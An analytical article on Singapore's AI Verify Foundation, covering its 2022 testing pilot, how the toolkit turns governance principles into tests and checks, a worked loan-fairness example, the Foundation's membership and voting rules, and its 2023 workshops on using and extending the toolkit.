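# Singapore's AI Verify Foundation: its 2023 launch, workshops and community events

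## The 2022 pilot: what AI Verify tests and what it leaves open

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company owned by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body that regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the country's digital economy. IMDA launched the Foundation on 7 June 2023 to gather an open-source community around AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that organisations use to assess their own AI systems. AI Verify came out as a pilot in May 2022. The main dispute about it, over how much a company proves by testing itself, stems from choices IMDA made at that time.

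### From guidance to testing

Singapore has no general law on AI. In January 2019 it released the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for private companies that deploy AI, and a second edition followed in January 2020. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the guide rests on two principles. Companies should be able to explain decisions made with AI and should reach them openly and fairly, and they should design their AI systems around people's interests. It gives advice on internal governance, the degree of human involvement in a decision, the handling of data and models, and communication with the people affected. A self-assessment checklist and a collection of company examples accompanied it. The lawyers Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* that the guide mentioned testing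 as an example of good practice but supplied no tool for it. A company could follow all of the advice and still have little evidence of this to show a customer.

The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in its explainer *AI Verify*, attributes the next step partly to the European Commission's plans, published in February 2020, for an AI law that might apply to companies outside Europe. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator within IMDA, kept to voluntary guidance but expected closer oversight of AI in future. By July 2021 it had set out a design in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021).

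Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the result on 25 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. AI Verify was a minimum viable product, an early version with just enough features for first users to test and comment on. The launch announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), names ten participants that had "already tested and/or provided feedback": AWS, DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI, and the IT company NCS jointly with Singapore's Land Transport Authority. This wording does not show how many of the ten ran the software on a real model. In a statement that IMDA published with the launch, the Land Transport Authority's chief executive said that its joint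 project with NCS had contributed to the early tests and that the agency was only beginning to explore AI.

The ministry also invited companies worldwide to join a pilot. They would get early access to the toolkit, use its reports with their own stakeholders and tell IMDA what to change. A week later, Teo said Singapore also wanted to develop benchmarks with this wider group, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The press release in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reports that over 50 local and multinational companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, showed "interest". This is a weak measure of use, since a company can express interest without ever testing a model.

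### From a principle to a check

The framework starts from ethical principles too general to test and breaks each one down until somebody can run a program or look for a document. The PDPC's 2021 design has five levels. With explainability as the example, and details from the Future of Privacy Forum, they work as follows:

1. The principle and its definition. Explainability is the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision and its overall behaviour.
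2. Testable criteria. One is that the developer runs methods that help users understand what drives the model. Another is that the developer shows a preference for models that can explain their decisions.
3. A testing process for each criterion. For the first, the developer runs software that works out how much each input contributes to the output. For the second, the developer writes down why it chose this model, with the risks and trade-offs.
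4. A metric. For the software test this is the set of contributions. For the written rationale it is the existence of the document.
5. A threshold, the value of the metric that counts as acceptable.

The pilot version left the fifth level empty. The PDPC had explained in 2021 that this was because AI was changing quickly and neither industry nor regulators had settled on acceptable values for most metrics. It hoped to add thresholds for particular contexts later.

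Level three is divided into technical tests, in which software measures the model, and process checks, which establish that the company has documentary evidence of some practice. The table in the OECD's *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* shows process checks for every principle in the pilot, but technical tests for only three principles (fairness, explainability and robustness). The pilot relied on documents alone to assess transparency, safety, accountability, human oversight and the repeatability of results.

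For the technical tests, IMDA mostly packaged existing open-source libraries. For explainability it used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs to rank them by influence. It used the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. The company installs the toolkit on its own machines, and the toolkit generates a report after the tests.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a reader of such a report gets, using a mock model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It is dated the day before the Foundation's launch, a year after the pilot. Of its 85 process checks, the imaginary company answers "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. A "Yes" means only that documentary evidence exists, whatever its quality. The front summary counts three out of three technical tests as "successfully run",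 which means only that the software finished running them. The model performs badly, with an accuracy of 50 per cent on the original data and 26 per cent once the robustness test has altered the inputs. The report later describes this drop as large and suggests remedies, but a manager who read only the summary page could easily mistake three out of three for a good mark.

### Eight principles or eleven

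Accounts of AI Verify give different numbers of principles, mostly because they describe it at different dates. The 2021 design listed twelve, with separate entries for repeatability (the owner can reproduce the system's results) and reproducibility (an independent party can). Merging the two gives eleven, but the pilot had checks for only eight of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's table marks the other three "Presently NA": security, data governance, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. The count is therefore eight if it includes only the principles a company could assess in 2022, or eleven if it includes every heading.

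By June 2023 IMDA had filled the gap, and the sample report has checks under all eleven headings, with fourteen for security, four for data governance and one for inclusive growth and well-being. The additions were all process checks, and the technical tests still covered the same three principles. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) adds that the toolkit handled classification and regression models but could not test generative AI.

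### A worked example: two groups of loan applicants

The fairness test is the one most likely to matter to people outside the company. In an invented example, a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and approves those the model predicts will repay. The bank tests the model on past cases with known outcomes, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
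|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repay | 800 | 600 | |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 80 | 120 | |
| Applicants who default | 200 | 400 | |
| Of these, wrongly approved | 40 | 80 | |
| False negative rate (refused, among those who repay) | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| False positive rate (approved, among those who default) | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| False discovery rate (defaulters, among those approved) | 5.3% | 14.3% | 9 points |
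| Approval rate | 76% | 56% | 20 points |

Whether the model is fair depends on the metric. Its false positive rate is the same for both groups, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is twice as likely to be turned away, as the false negative rate shows. The bank can't simply close every gap. Suppose it improves the model so that only 60 good payers in group B are refused, which lowers that group's false negative rate to 10 per cent. It now approves 620 people in group B, of whom 80, or 12.9 per cent, default, compared with 5.3 per cent in group A. Both error rates now match, but the false discovery rates still differ by 7.6 points because a larger share of group B defaults to begin with in these invented data.

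The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges in its guide to the toolkit's fairness metrics that more than twenty such metrics exist and that no model can satisfy all of them at once. It offers a short decision tree for choosing one. The user says whether fairness in this case is about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions, then which group's treatment is the greater worry, then whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's hiring example, an employer who cares most that qualified candidates get the job, and who keeps a human in the decision, ends up with the true positive rate. A bank that gave the same answers would find a gap of 10 points (90 per cent of good payers approved in group A, 80 per cent in group B). A bank that worried instead about lending to people who will default would have reason to pick the false positive rate and would report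 no gap, though it too would have used the tool as intended.

In the sample report, a mock credit model has a gap between genders in the false discovery rate of 0.04 for one predicted outcome and 0.01 for the other. According to the report, the company need do nothing further if it considers the gap negligible and acceptable. Otherwise, it might look at its data, its model settings or a corrective algorithm. The report gives no threshold at which a gap becomes too large, in line with the policy of "no pass or fail" stated in the primer.

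### Does a self-test prove anything?

In this example, the company decides whether to take the test at all. It also supplies the model and the test data, names the sensitive attribute, picks the metric, judges whether the gap is acceptable and chooses who sees the report. It may do all of this in good faith, but a customer or rejected applicant who is given a favourable report can't tell whether it did or simply made convenient choices. The process checks record the company's account of its own documents, so most of the principles are never checked against outside evidence.

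*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum survey of AI governance tools from around the world, including Singapore's, found that such tools can create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone also evaluates the tools. One of its examples is SHAP, the method behind AI Verify's explainability test. Scholars have widely criticised SHAP as an unreliable way to explain models, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The survey did not test AI Verify, so it gives a reason for suspicion but no measured failure rate. However, a small error in the Foundation's own fairness guide suggests that the concern is justified. The guide swaps two definitions, describing the false negative rate as errors among actual negatives and the false positive rate as errors among actual positives. A bank that chose its metric from those definitions could monitor the wrong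 group of applicants.

According to IMDA, AI Verify was meant to check an owner's claims about a system against test results, never to do what the objection demands. It does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. The launch announcement and the OECD article describe this position in nearly the same terms. IMDA says self-testing is deliberate because it keeps the data and model inside the company, which makes it easier for firms with trade secrets or customer records to take part.

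This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses IMDA of handing out safety certificates, but it is less convincing given that the same launch announcement promised that companies could demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner". The fairness gap is objective in the sense that anyone with the same model, data and metric would compute the same number. Outsiders cannot verify it, however, because the model and data stay in-house. According to the sample report, only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. This modest safeguard rules out editing a bad number, but it does not stop a company from running the test three times on different data and showing the best result.

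A self-test can inform the company that runs it. A bank that had never compared refusals across groups would learn about the 10-point difference, and the 29 "No" answers would give it a usable list of work to do. That seems a real benefit, and probably the main one the pilot offered, but it is different from the public trust that IMDA advertised.

### Thresholds, outside testers and the law

IMDA regarded the pilot as unfinished. The OECD article describes a plan for companies to pool their experience into benchmarks for each industry, and for independent testers, advisers and certification bodies to emerge around the tool. Either development would weaken the objection considerably.

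Thresholds have proved the harder of the two. IMDA's caution has some merit, because a borrowed threshold can be worse than none. Kaye and Dixon's example is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Programmers have since built the rule into fairness software for different purposes. The invented bank would fail it, because its approval rates of 56 and 76 per cent give a ratio of about 74 per cent. It is far from clear that a rule made for hiring should decide a question about credit. Still, IMDA's caution has lasted a long time. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, as updated in May 2025, has four elements: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. The number of process checks has grown to 106, but the threshold is no longer among the elements.

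In the 2022 pilot, companies tested their own AI systems. The toolkit supports "both third-party independent testing and self-assessment", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the Foundation has since begun to accredit testing firms.

As the pilot neared its first anniversary, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that AI Verify's success would depend on wider recognition and adoption. Companies would have to be able to get the tool at little or no cost. IMDA would have to convince them that it was technically sound, worked on newer and larger models and did not expose their secrets. The tool would also have to stay useful under foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. IMDA met the first condition when it made the code open source in June 2023. But the tool fell seriously short of the second because it was limited to older kinds of model, and public attention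 had by then moved to chatbots. These conditions all concern whether companies would want to use AI Verify, and a tool could meet every one of them without giving a loan applicant any information.

Legal scholars have asked whether voluntary tools are enough. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) class Singapore's approach as "quasi-regulation", in which the government influences companies without binding them. They see advantages for a small state that imports most of its technology, but doubt that the approach secures long-term accountability, and suggest that Singapore could add stronger accountability measures while keeping its collaborative style. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare eight jurisdictions, including Singapore, and observe that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute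 yet carry no penalty for ignoring it, a point that also applies to process checks. They also do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance.

Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, published in August 2026, offers the best defence of the model. Lim argues that AI Verify was never supposed to work alone. Enforceable laws already cover data protection, cybersecurity and online safety, and Parliament has shown that it can pass a narrow statute within weeks, as it did in 2024 against deepfakes of election candidates. Voluntary tests may also become requirements in practice once buyers and insurers start asking for them. This argument improves on IMDA's original reply because it explains where the compulsion comes from, but it still leaves much to chance for the invented loan applicants. The 10-point gap would have consequences only if an existing law covered it, or if a regulator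 or large customer insisted on seeing the figure, and nothing in the pilot obliged the bank to compute it.

The case for running a pilot is fairly strong. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore and concluded that some shortcomings may appear only when organisations use a tool. Kaye's list of what needs a closer look includes how metrics are chosen and interpreted, and the interests and motives of the people who run the tests.

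## The June 2023 launch: members, open code and who decides

During the pilot, IMDA decided what AI Verify would test, with advice from companies. On 7 June 2023 it offered to share that work through the AI Verify Foundation. Josephine Teo announced the foundation at ATxAI, the AI conference within Asia Tech x Singapore, a yearly technology event that IMDA co-organises. On the same day, IMDA publicly released the toolkit's code and published a discussion paper on generative AI.

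### What IMDA announced

IMDA gave the Foundation three missions. It should build a community that contributes to testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices. It should provide a neutral platform where organisations can work together on testing and governing AI. And it should recruit advocates who spread AI testing through education and outreach. The Foundation's membership charter also includes marketing in this third mission.

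Seven organisations joined as premier members, with a vote on the Foundation's Governing Committee: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company backed by Singapore's state investor Temasek. Others, including Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines, became general members, who have no vote. IMDA's press release circulated in two versions with different counts of general members: "more than 50" in the copy Microsoft posted and "more than 60" in the newswire copy. Both can be true, but *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (Chia, 2023), a Straits Times report, puts the whole membership at 60 or more, which fits the higher figure better.

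IMDA opened the code because methods for testing AI were immature and it wanted to "crowd in" expertise from industry and researchers. Teo said that the government could not do the job alone. The toolkit's most obvious gap was generative AI, which it could not yet test. IMDA maintained that its existing principles still applied to such systems, and hoped that outside contributors would extend the toolkit to them as the science developed.

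### The discussion paper

IMDA's discussion paper, written with Aicadium, covers six risks of generative AI: mistakes and "hallucinations" (false statements that sound convincing), loss of privacy, disinformation together with toxic content and cyber-threats, copyright disputes, embedded bias, and poor alignment with human values. In examples from the paper that Chia reports, ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and accused a law professor, and image generators asked for an "African worker" drew people in ragged clothes with primitive tools.

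In response, IMDA and Aicadium proposed work in six areas: accountability, data, model development and deployment, third-party assurance and evaluation, longer-term safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. Their ideas included a framework for dividing responsibility between the parties that build and use a model, and standards for what developers should disclose.

IMDA said it did not intend to introduce a general AI law at that time, arguing that effective regulation needs technical tools and standards, most of which were still under development. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Nigeria and the European Union are also building the capacity to evaluate general-purpose AI and leaving obligations for later. IMDA described its work on tools and standards as groundwork for future regulation.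 If regulation follows, it will probably draw on whatever tests exist by then, so it matters who decides what the Foundation builds, even while using its tools is voluntary.

### Who votes

Under the charter, each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee. The representatives elect a chair, who may appoint additional people to attend without a vote. General members can attend only if the committee allows it, for example as observers or guests.

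The committee aims for consensus. When it votes, each representative has one vote and a simple majority decides, provided at least two-thirds of the representatives are present. The chair has a casting vote in a tie. An electronic vote without a meeting needs a majority of the whole committee, and a change to the charter needs two-thirds of all representatives.

The AI Verify Foundation now lists nine premier members. Aicadium is no longer among them, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Dell and Resaro, a Singapore company that tests AI systems, have joined. The table applies the charter's rules to both line-ups, assuming that nobody present abstains.

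| | Seven premier members (2023) | Nine premier members (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes held by members other than IMDA | 6 | 8 |
| Representatives needed for a quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Fewest votes that can carry a decision at a meeting | 3 | 4, or 3 with the chair's casting vote |
| Votes needed to amend the charter | 5 | 6 |

In 2023, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce together had just enough votes to hold a valid meeting and rewrite the charter without IMDA. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so one corporate group held two of those five votes. The charter doesn't limit how many votes a corporate group can hold.

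Most of the votes also went to companies that sell AI technology. Of the ten participants that IMDA named when it launched the pilot, only Google and Microsoft became premier members in June 2023. The bank DBS and Singapore Airlines, which had their own AI systems to check, joined without voting rights.

The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, although it may hold open community meetings. Outsiders can read all of the toolkit's code but may not be able to find out which tests the committee discussed and dropped.

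### Who owns the company

These votes carry less weight than the table suggests, because IMDA wholly owns the Foundation, as its *About the Foundation* page confirms. A footnote to the charter states that premier and general members are partners by contract only. They have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives members of a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. These rights ordinarily include voting on the company's constitution and directors.

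The committee's duties are also mostly advisory. It provides "guidance" on strategy, the product roadmap and contractual membership, and votes on related matters. At the launch, IMDA wrote in its press release that the premier members would "guide" the Foundation's strategy and roadmap, but in the attached fact sheet it wrote that they would "set" them. The charter has no procedure for resolving a conflict between the committee's vote and the wishes of IMDA, as owner. IMDA would presumably prevail, because it has the legal power over the company, and the public might never hear of the disagreement.

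Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at IMDA who developed the toolkit, chairs the foundation, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page. If this is the elected position described in the charter, an IMDA executive has the casting vote in any tie. The executive director, Shameek Kundu, came from industry. He was chief data officer at Standard Chartered Bank until 2020 and then worked for TruEra, an AI testing start-up, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025).

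Allen and colleagues see IMDA as still playing the leading role, with industry partners meant to become more active over time. Legally, that seems about right. It leaves two objections, that the companies can steer the Foundation and that the Foundation isn't neutral. The more power IMDA keeps, the weaker the first objection becomes and the stronger the second.

### Do technology companies steer the tests of their own products?

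The charge that they do is mostly an inference from the charter, though critics have raised the general problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the developers of the most advanced AI largely control how others evaluate them, including what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The danger is capture, in which an industry comes to run its own oversight for its own benefit. Kalkar and colleagues are writing mainly about proposals in the United States, and some of them work for organisations devoted to independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the matter. Still, the premier members have a milder version of some of these powers, since they privately advise the Foundation on which tests to develop.

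Ausma Bernot, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, warned more broadly that Singapore's partnerships with technology companies could make it "overly reliant" on them in the medium to long term. Her warning appeared in Eco-Business' early 2024 report, *Singapore embraces AI to solve everyday problems*.

The companies had commercial reasons to join. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a collection of statements issued with the launch, IBM's Singapore head said that the company supported the framework in its own AI governance platform. Aicadium's representative said that it was committed to developing third-party AI test labs, which were close to one of the six areas in the discussion paper it had just written with IMDA. Aicadium was therefore helping the government explain the need for a service that the company itself hoped to provide, though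 test labs may well be a good idea.

Before the Foundation existed, IMDA built two fairness libraries into the pilot toolkit, and both came from companies that are now premier members: AIF360 from IBM and Fairlearn from Microsoft. This is weak evidence that the tests favour those companies, because both libraries are public and anyone can recompute their metrics using standard formulas.

Leaving out a test would be a much easier way to steer the Foundation than rigging a formula. If a test might make a member's product look bad, the committee could choose never to recommend it for the roadmap, and the confidentiality rule would hide that choice. There was little to gain from this in June 2023, but the incentive grew when the Foundation turned to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots, because several premier members sell LLMs.

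The main reply to these objections is the Foundation's licence, the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, provided that they keep the original notices and mark the files they have changed. Contributors submit new code on the same terms and must certify that they have the right to do so. Members own whatever intellectual property they create with the code, so a company can build a commercial product on it. A consumer group that thinks a test is missing can also write the test and publish its own version of the toolkit without asking IMDA or Google. Salesforce's representative said that this sort of openness would create "a level playing field".

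Because the code is open, anyone can inspect the calculation to see whether a test is rigged. Open code does less to address the concern that a needed test is missing, because somebody outside the committee has to notice the gap and have the time and skill to fill it, and few people contributed code in the Foundation's first year. The licence also gives no right to use the AI Verify name, so a critic's version could be better than the original and still lack the official standing that makes a customer ask for the report.

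Some evidence suggests that the tests can find real problems. Eco-Business reports, citing IMDA, that the toolkit highlighted racial bias in data when Huawei tried it, and that UBS received reminders that certain attributes in its data could affect a model's fairness. But neither company is a premier member, so these cases can't show how the Foundation would treat a test that hurt a premier member.

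Simon Chesterman, a senior director at the government programme AI Singapore, defends working with industry by arguing that its standards and choices "will always be the first line of defence" against problems with AI. This is a good reason to involve companies, but a much weaker one for giving them all but one of the votes.

### Is a government subsidiary a neutral platform?

IMDA both promotes the digital economy and regulates parts of it, through separate divisions. Allen and colleagues think this combination has probably helped Singapore's collaborative style of making rules. But IMDA, which owns the Foundation, wants companies to adopt AI and has committed itself to voluntary testing, so tests that showed serious failures across Singapore's banks would be awkward for it. This too is an inference from IMDA's position, and there is no public evidence that it has blocked or softened a test.

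IMDA, a government agency, has not always made clear that it wholly owns the Foundation. In DPEX Network's *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future*, Wong, a senior IMDA official, calls the Foundation "an industry consortium of over 200 companies", which describes the membership fairly but leaves out IMDA's ownership.

State ownership probably helps the Foundation stay neutral between rival companies. Google and Microsoft might each hesitate to put work into a toolkit the other owned, but neither competes with IMDA. At the launch conference, Kathy Baxter of Salesforce also praised the Foundation for bringing in more than "the same handful of individuals" to make decisions. It is much harder to call the Foundation neutral between companies and the people affected by their products. The chair could appoint a consumer advocate or an academic to the Governing Committee,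 but that person would have no vote.

Government ownership does not by itself disqualify the Foundation. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the body which approves independent evaluators may sit inside a regulatory agency, and are more concerned with keeping the evaluators financially independent of the companies they evaluate. By that standard, the Foundation's newest role deserves closer attention than its ownership. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that the Foundation planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. Resaro, one of its premier members, sells AI testing. The Foundation could therefore end up judging a company that has a vote on its committee, or that company's competitors. The Foundation has published criteria for accreditation, such as technical competence and financial sustainability, and the committee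 may have no part in individual decisions. But the charter does not require members with a conflict of interest to stand aside.

The partnership could plausibly serve both the public and the companies. Technology companies want more organisations to adopt AI, the government wants them to use it responsibly, and both aims depend on public trust. Everyone involved benefits if a shared toolkit helps a bank find a flaw in its credit model before the model turns down the wrong people. The argument works as long as these interests coincide, but it is much weaker for a test that would protect the public and reduce a premier member's sales, because the people who would benefit from the test have no vote and cannot see the minutes. The committee could let them see the minutes without amending the charter, which already allows it to waive confidentiality.

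## The 2023 meet-up and workshops: using, extending and changing the toolkit

In September and October 2023, the Foundation offered to teach people how the parts of the AI Verify software work together, which anyone who wants to add a missing test needs to know.

The Foundation told members about the classes at its first in-person meet-up, on 31 August 2023 at PIXEL, an IMDA venue in Singapore. Denise Wong gave the keynote on the Foundation's aims, Ong Chen Hui presented its roadmap, and Lee Wan Sie described Singapore's early thinking on governing generative AI. All three worked for IMDA. The audience also watched a demonstration video of the toolkit and could visit a help desk called the "tech clinic". The AI Verify Foundation (2023) reported an "overwhelming" turnout but gave no number.

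The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Workshops 2023* (2023) lists three small-group sessions with the development team:

| Workshop | Date and length | Prerequisite | Promised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to use AI Verify | 22 September, 1.5 hours | None listed | Attendees can confidently use the toolkit on their own models |
| How to build plugins | 6 October, 3 hours | None listed | Attendees can build complete plugins |
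| Architecture deep dive | 19 October, 3 hours | The plugin workshop | Attendees can change the toolkit's core |

The Foundation marked the second and third workshops as full but did not give their capacity. It does not seem to have published an account of any of the three, so it is unclear how many people came or what they later built. The workshop outlines are short, but the toolkit's documentation covers the same topics in detail.

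### Using the toolkit

Users of the early toolkit designed the report before running any tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, they either started from a ready-made template or dragged "widgets", which are pieces of the report such as a bar chart of fairness metrics, onto a blank page. The widgets they chose determined which technical tests and process checks the report needed, and they then had to provide only the files and answers for those.

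The technical tests are "black-box" tests, which examine how the model responds to data without looking at its inner workings. The user supplies the model as a saved file, together with test data. For the process checks, the user works through 11 checklists with 85 criteria in total, and the toolkit tracks how many are complete.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Deploy Your Plugin*, a guide to the current version, goes through a whole run with a sample credit model:

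1. The user uploads the model file and labels it as a classification model, one that sorts cases into categories.
2. The user uploads the dataset.
3. The user creates a project and places a widget on the report page.
4. For the test behind that widget, the user selects the model, the data, the column that holds the real outcomes (here, whether the borrower defaulted) and the feature of interest (here, gender).
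5. The test runs, and its status changes from "pending" to "success" or "error".
6. The user fills in any form that the report requires.
7. The user selects the saved test result and form answers, and the report opens as a web page.

Ninety minutes is probably enough to learn the technical tests, particularly with technical staff in the room, so the promise of confident use was plausible for that part of the toolkit. It was optimistic for the process checks, which need far more time. Ninety minutes divided among 85 criteria leaves little more than a minute for each, and a company has to find documentary evidence for every "Yes".

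In the current version, the user picks from saved results, which makes it easier for a company to show only its best one. Saved results also let companies use the same result in several reports without repeating a slow test. A widget can display the name of the data file and the time of the test, so a reader could learn which data produced the result, but not how many other runs the company left out.

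### Building a plugin

A plugin is a package that adds something to the toolkit. The Foundation supplies its own tests in this form too, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Extensibility* describes, so an outsider who writes a new test uses the same mechanism as the official team. A plugin contains at least one of four kinds of component:

- An algorithm runs a technical test on a model.
- An input block is a form in which the user enters information.
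- A widget displays results or text in the report.
- A template is a reusable report layout, such as the standard summary report for classification models.

The fairness test shows how the components work together. The AI Verify Foundation's *Widget* includes an example widget that depends on the fairness algorithm for classification models and on an input block called "fairness_tree", presumably the form for the decision tree used to choose a metric. The steps from input to chart are as follows.

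First, the user places the widget on the page. A small file included with the widget lists the components it depends on, which the toolkit uses to determine which algorithm to run and which form to show. The user selects the model and data and enters any other settings. An "input schema" file specifies the settings the algorithm accepts, including which are required and their types. The algorithm then runs and stores its results, and the software checks them against an "output schema", which specifies their required format. Finally, the widget fetches the results and the form answers and draws the chart.

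The widget uses identifiers to find the right results. Every plugin needs a unique identifier, and every component needs one that is unique within its plugin. Two developers can therefore both name a component "fairness" in their own plugins without their charts showing each other's results.

In the AI Verify Foundation's *Creating your First Algorithm Component*, the user names a column of the data and the algorithm returns the values in that column. This exercise is much simpler than a fairness test and does not test the model at all. The algorithm's output schema requires a list of at least ten numbers. In the companion exercise, a widget prints this list under a first and last name that the user typed into a form. This is a sensible way to learn, because a beginner sees every connection working before dealing with any statistics.

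It also shows the limits of the automatic checks. A schema can confirm that the output is a list of numbers, but not that the numbers are right. An algorithm that swapped the false negative and false positive rates, the mistake in the Foundation's fairness guide, would pass as long as its output had the correct form. To catch such an error, someone who understands the metric has to read the code.

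The plugin workshop also covered how to use the toolkit. If that part took as long as it did in the first workshop, attendees had about an hour and a half left for plugins. They could still plausibly have built complete ones, as promised, because the developer tools automate much of the routine work. One command generates the skeleton of an algorithm, with notes on where to edit, and others do the same for a widget or an input block. A "playground" displays a widget before the developer installs it. Another command packs the finished plugin into a zip file, which the developer can share and any user can upload. Developers must still work out for themselves whether a new test measures something worth knowing, which takes far longer than an afternoon.

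### Changing the core

The third workshop dealt with the software that all plugins depend on. The AI Verify Foundation's *Build and run from source code*, which describes an early version, has the user run five programs:

- The portal is the website, running on the company's own machine, where the user designs reports and starts tests.
- The API gateway connects the portal to the other parts.
- The test engine runs the algorithms.
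- MongoDB is a database.
- Redis is a fast, temporary data store of the kind that developers often use to pass messages between programs.

These parts depend on one another in ways a newcomer would not guess. For example, a company that moves the portal to a different address also has to add that address to the gateway's settings and restart the gateway.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Installing AI Verify Developer Tools*, a programmer needed three parts of the main toolkit to develop a plugin: the core of the test engine, its accompanying modules, and a shared library for the visual side. The engine also relied on version 1.5.3 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, and did not support pandas 2. Developers whose existing code needed the newer version had to adapt it. Anyone who upgraded pandas in the core would have had to make sure that the existing algorithms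 still worked. Because changes to the core could break existing code, it made sense to require the plugin workshop first.

The Foundation has since reorganised much of this. The test engine reached version 2.0.0 on 17 April 2025, according to piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine*, and programmers can now install it separately with one command. PyPI, the index of Python software, lists 13 packages from the Foundation: the engine, Project Moonshot (its toolkit for applications built on large language models) and 11 packages of tests. A data scientist can run a test from the command line and upload the result to the portal, where a compliance officer combines it with the checklists. The engine now uses pandas 2.2.2, so a plugin from October 2023 may need revision. The toolkit still has the same four kinds of component, and what people learned in the plugin workshop is probably still more applicable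 than what they learned about the core.

### Four criticisms of the early version

*Verifying AI* (Lim and Chng, 2024), a journal comment, is the fullest outside assessment of the toolkit from this period. Sun Sun Lim of Singapore Management University and Gerry Chng of the consultancy Deloitte submitted it in March 2024, nearly five months after the last workshop. They assessed version 0.10, which they still classed as a minimum viable product, and named four limitations.

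The toolkit handled only classification and regression models from four common software libraries, but Lim and Chng wanted it to cover language, computer vision, time series and automated machine learning as well. One early user had found it hard to test a human resources chatbot. The complaint about computer vision is slightly overstated, because the toolkit already had a test that degrades images to see whether a model still recognises them, and the article lists that test.

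The Foundation has dealt with part of this. The toolkit's API Connector can send data to a model on the company's own server, so the library behind the model no longer matters, although the feature handled only tabular data at first. Version 2.0 added support for custom models in PyTorch, another popular library. But the technical tests still cover only tabular and image models, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, so the company with the chatbot would have to use Project Moonshot.

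Lim and Chng also found the messaging unclear. They noted that developers, governance specialists and risk managers all had to work from the same general material, and recommended separate pages for each. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* now addresses much of this criticism with a flowchart that directs organisations to suitable guidance, one tutorial video for users and another for developers.

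The Foundation had published only three accounts of adoption, from IBM, Singapore Airlines and the recruitment software company X0PA, with little about how each had installed the toolkit or what changed as a result. A questionnaire on the Foundation's website now covers some of what was missing, such as which model a company tested, what went wrong, how long it took and what the company did next. But it also includes the question "How does AI Verify help you demonstrate trustworthy AI?", so companies that found it did not help are unlikely to respond.

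The last criticism was that the project was small. Lim and Chng saw little activity on GitHub, the website where the Foundation keeps the toolkit's code, and counted only 14 active contributors after removing two automated accounts.

### Did the workshops bring in contributors?

The workshops probably produced few new contributors, though the evidence is poor. Without an earlier count of contributors or an attendance figure for the workshops, nobody can measure their effect. The 14 contributors listed presumably included members of the team that built the toolkit, so even if all the others had learned the code in October 2023, the workshops would have produced only a handful.

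The count of 14 contributors on GitHub would leave out an organisation that built a plugin only for its own use. A bank could send a programmer to the plugin workshop, build a test for its own credit models and install it without submitting any code. The workshop would have done what the Foundation promised. But a private plugin does not help other users, and the Foundation had opened the code to pool expertise.

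Both developer workshops filled up, so the immediate limit on attendance was class size rather than interest. Lim and Chng recommended more training sessions, a dedicated community role and partnerships with professional bodies. The tutorial videos have no limit on places, but viewers do not get the direct help that attendees had from the toolkit's developers. The developers' video introduces the architecture, but its exercises cover only an algorithm and a widget, so it does not replace the third workshop.

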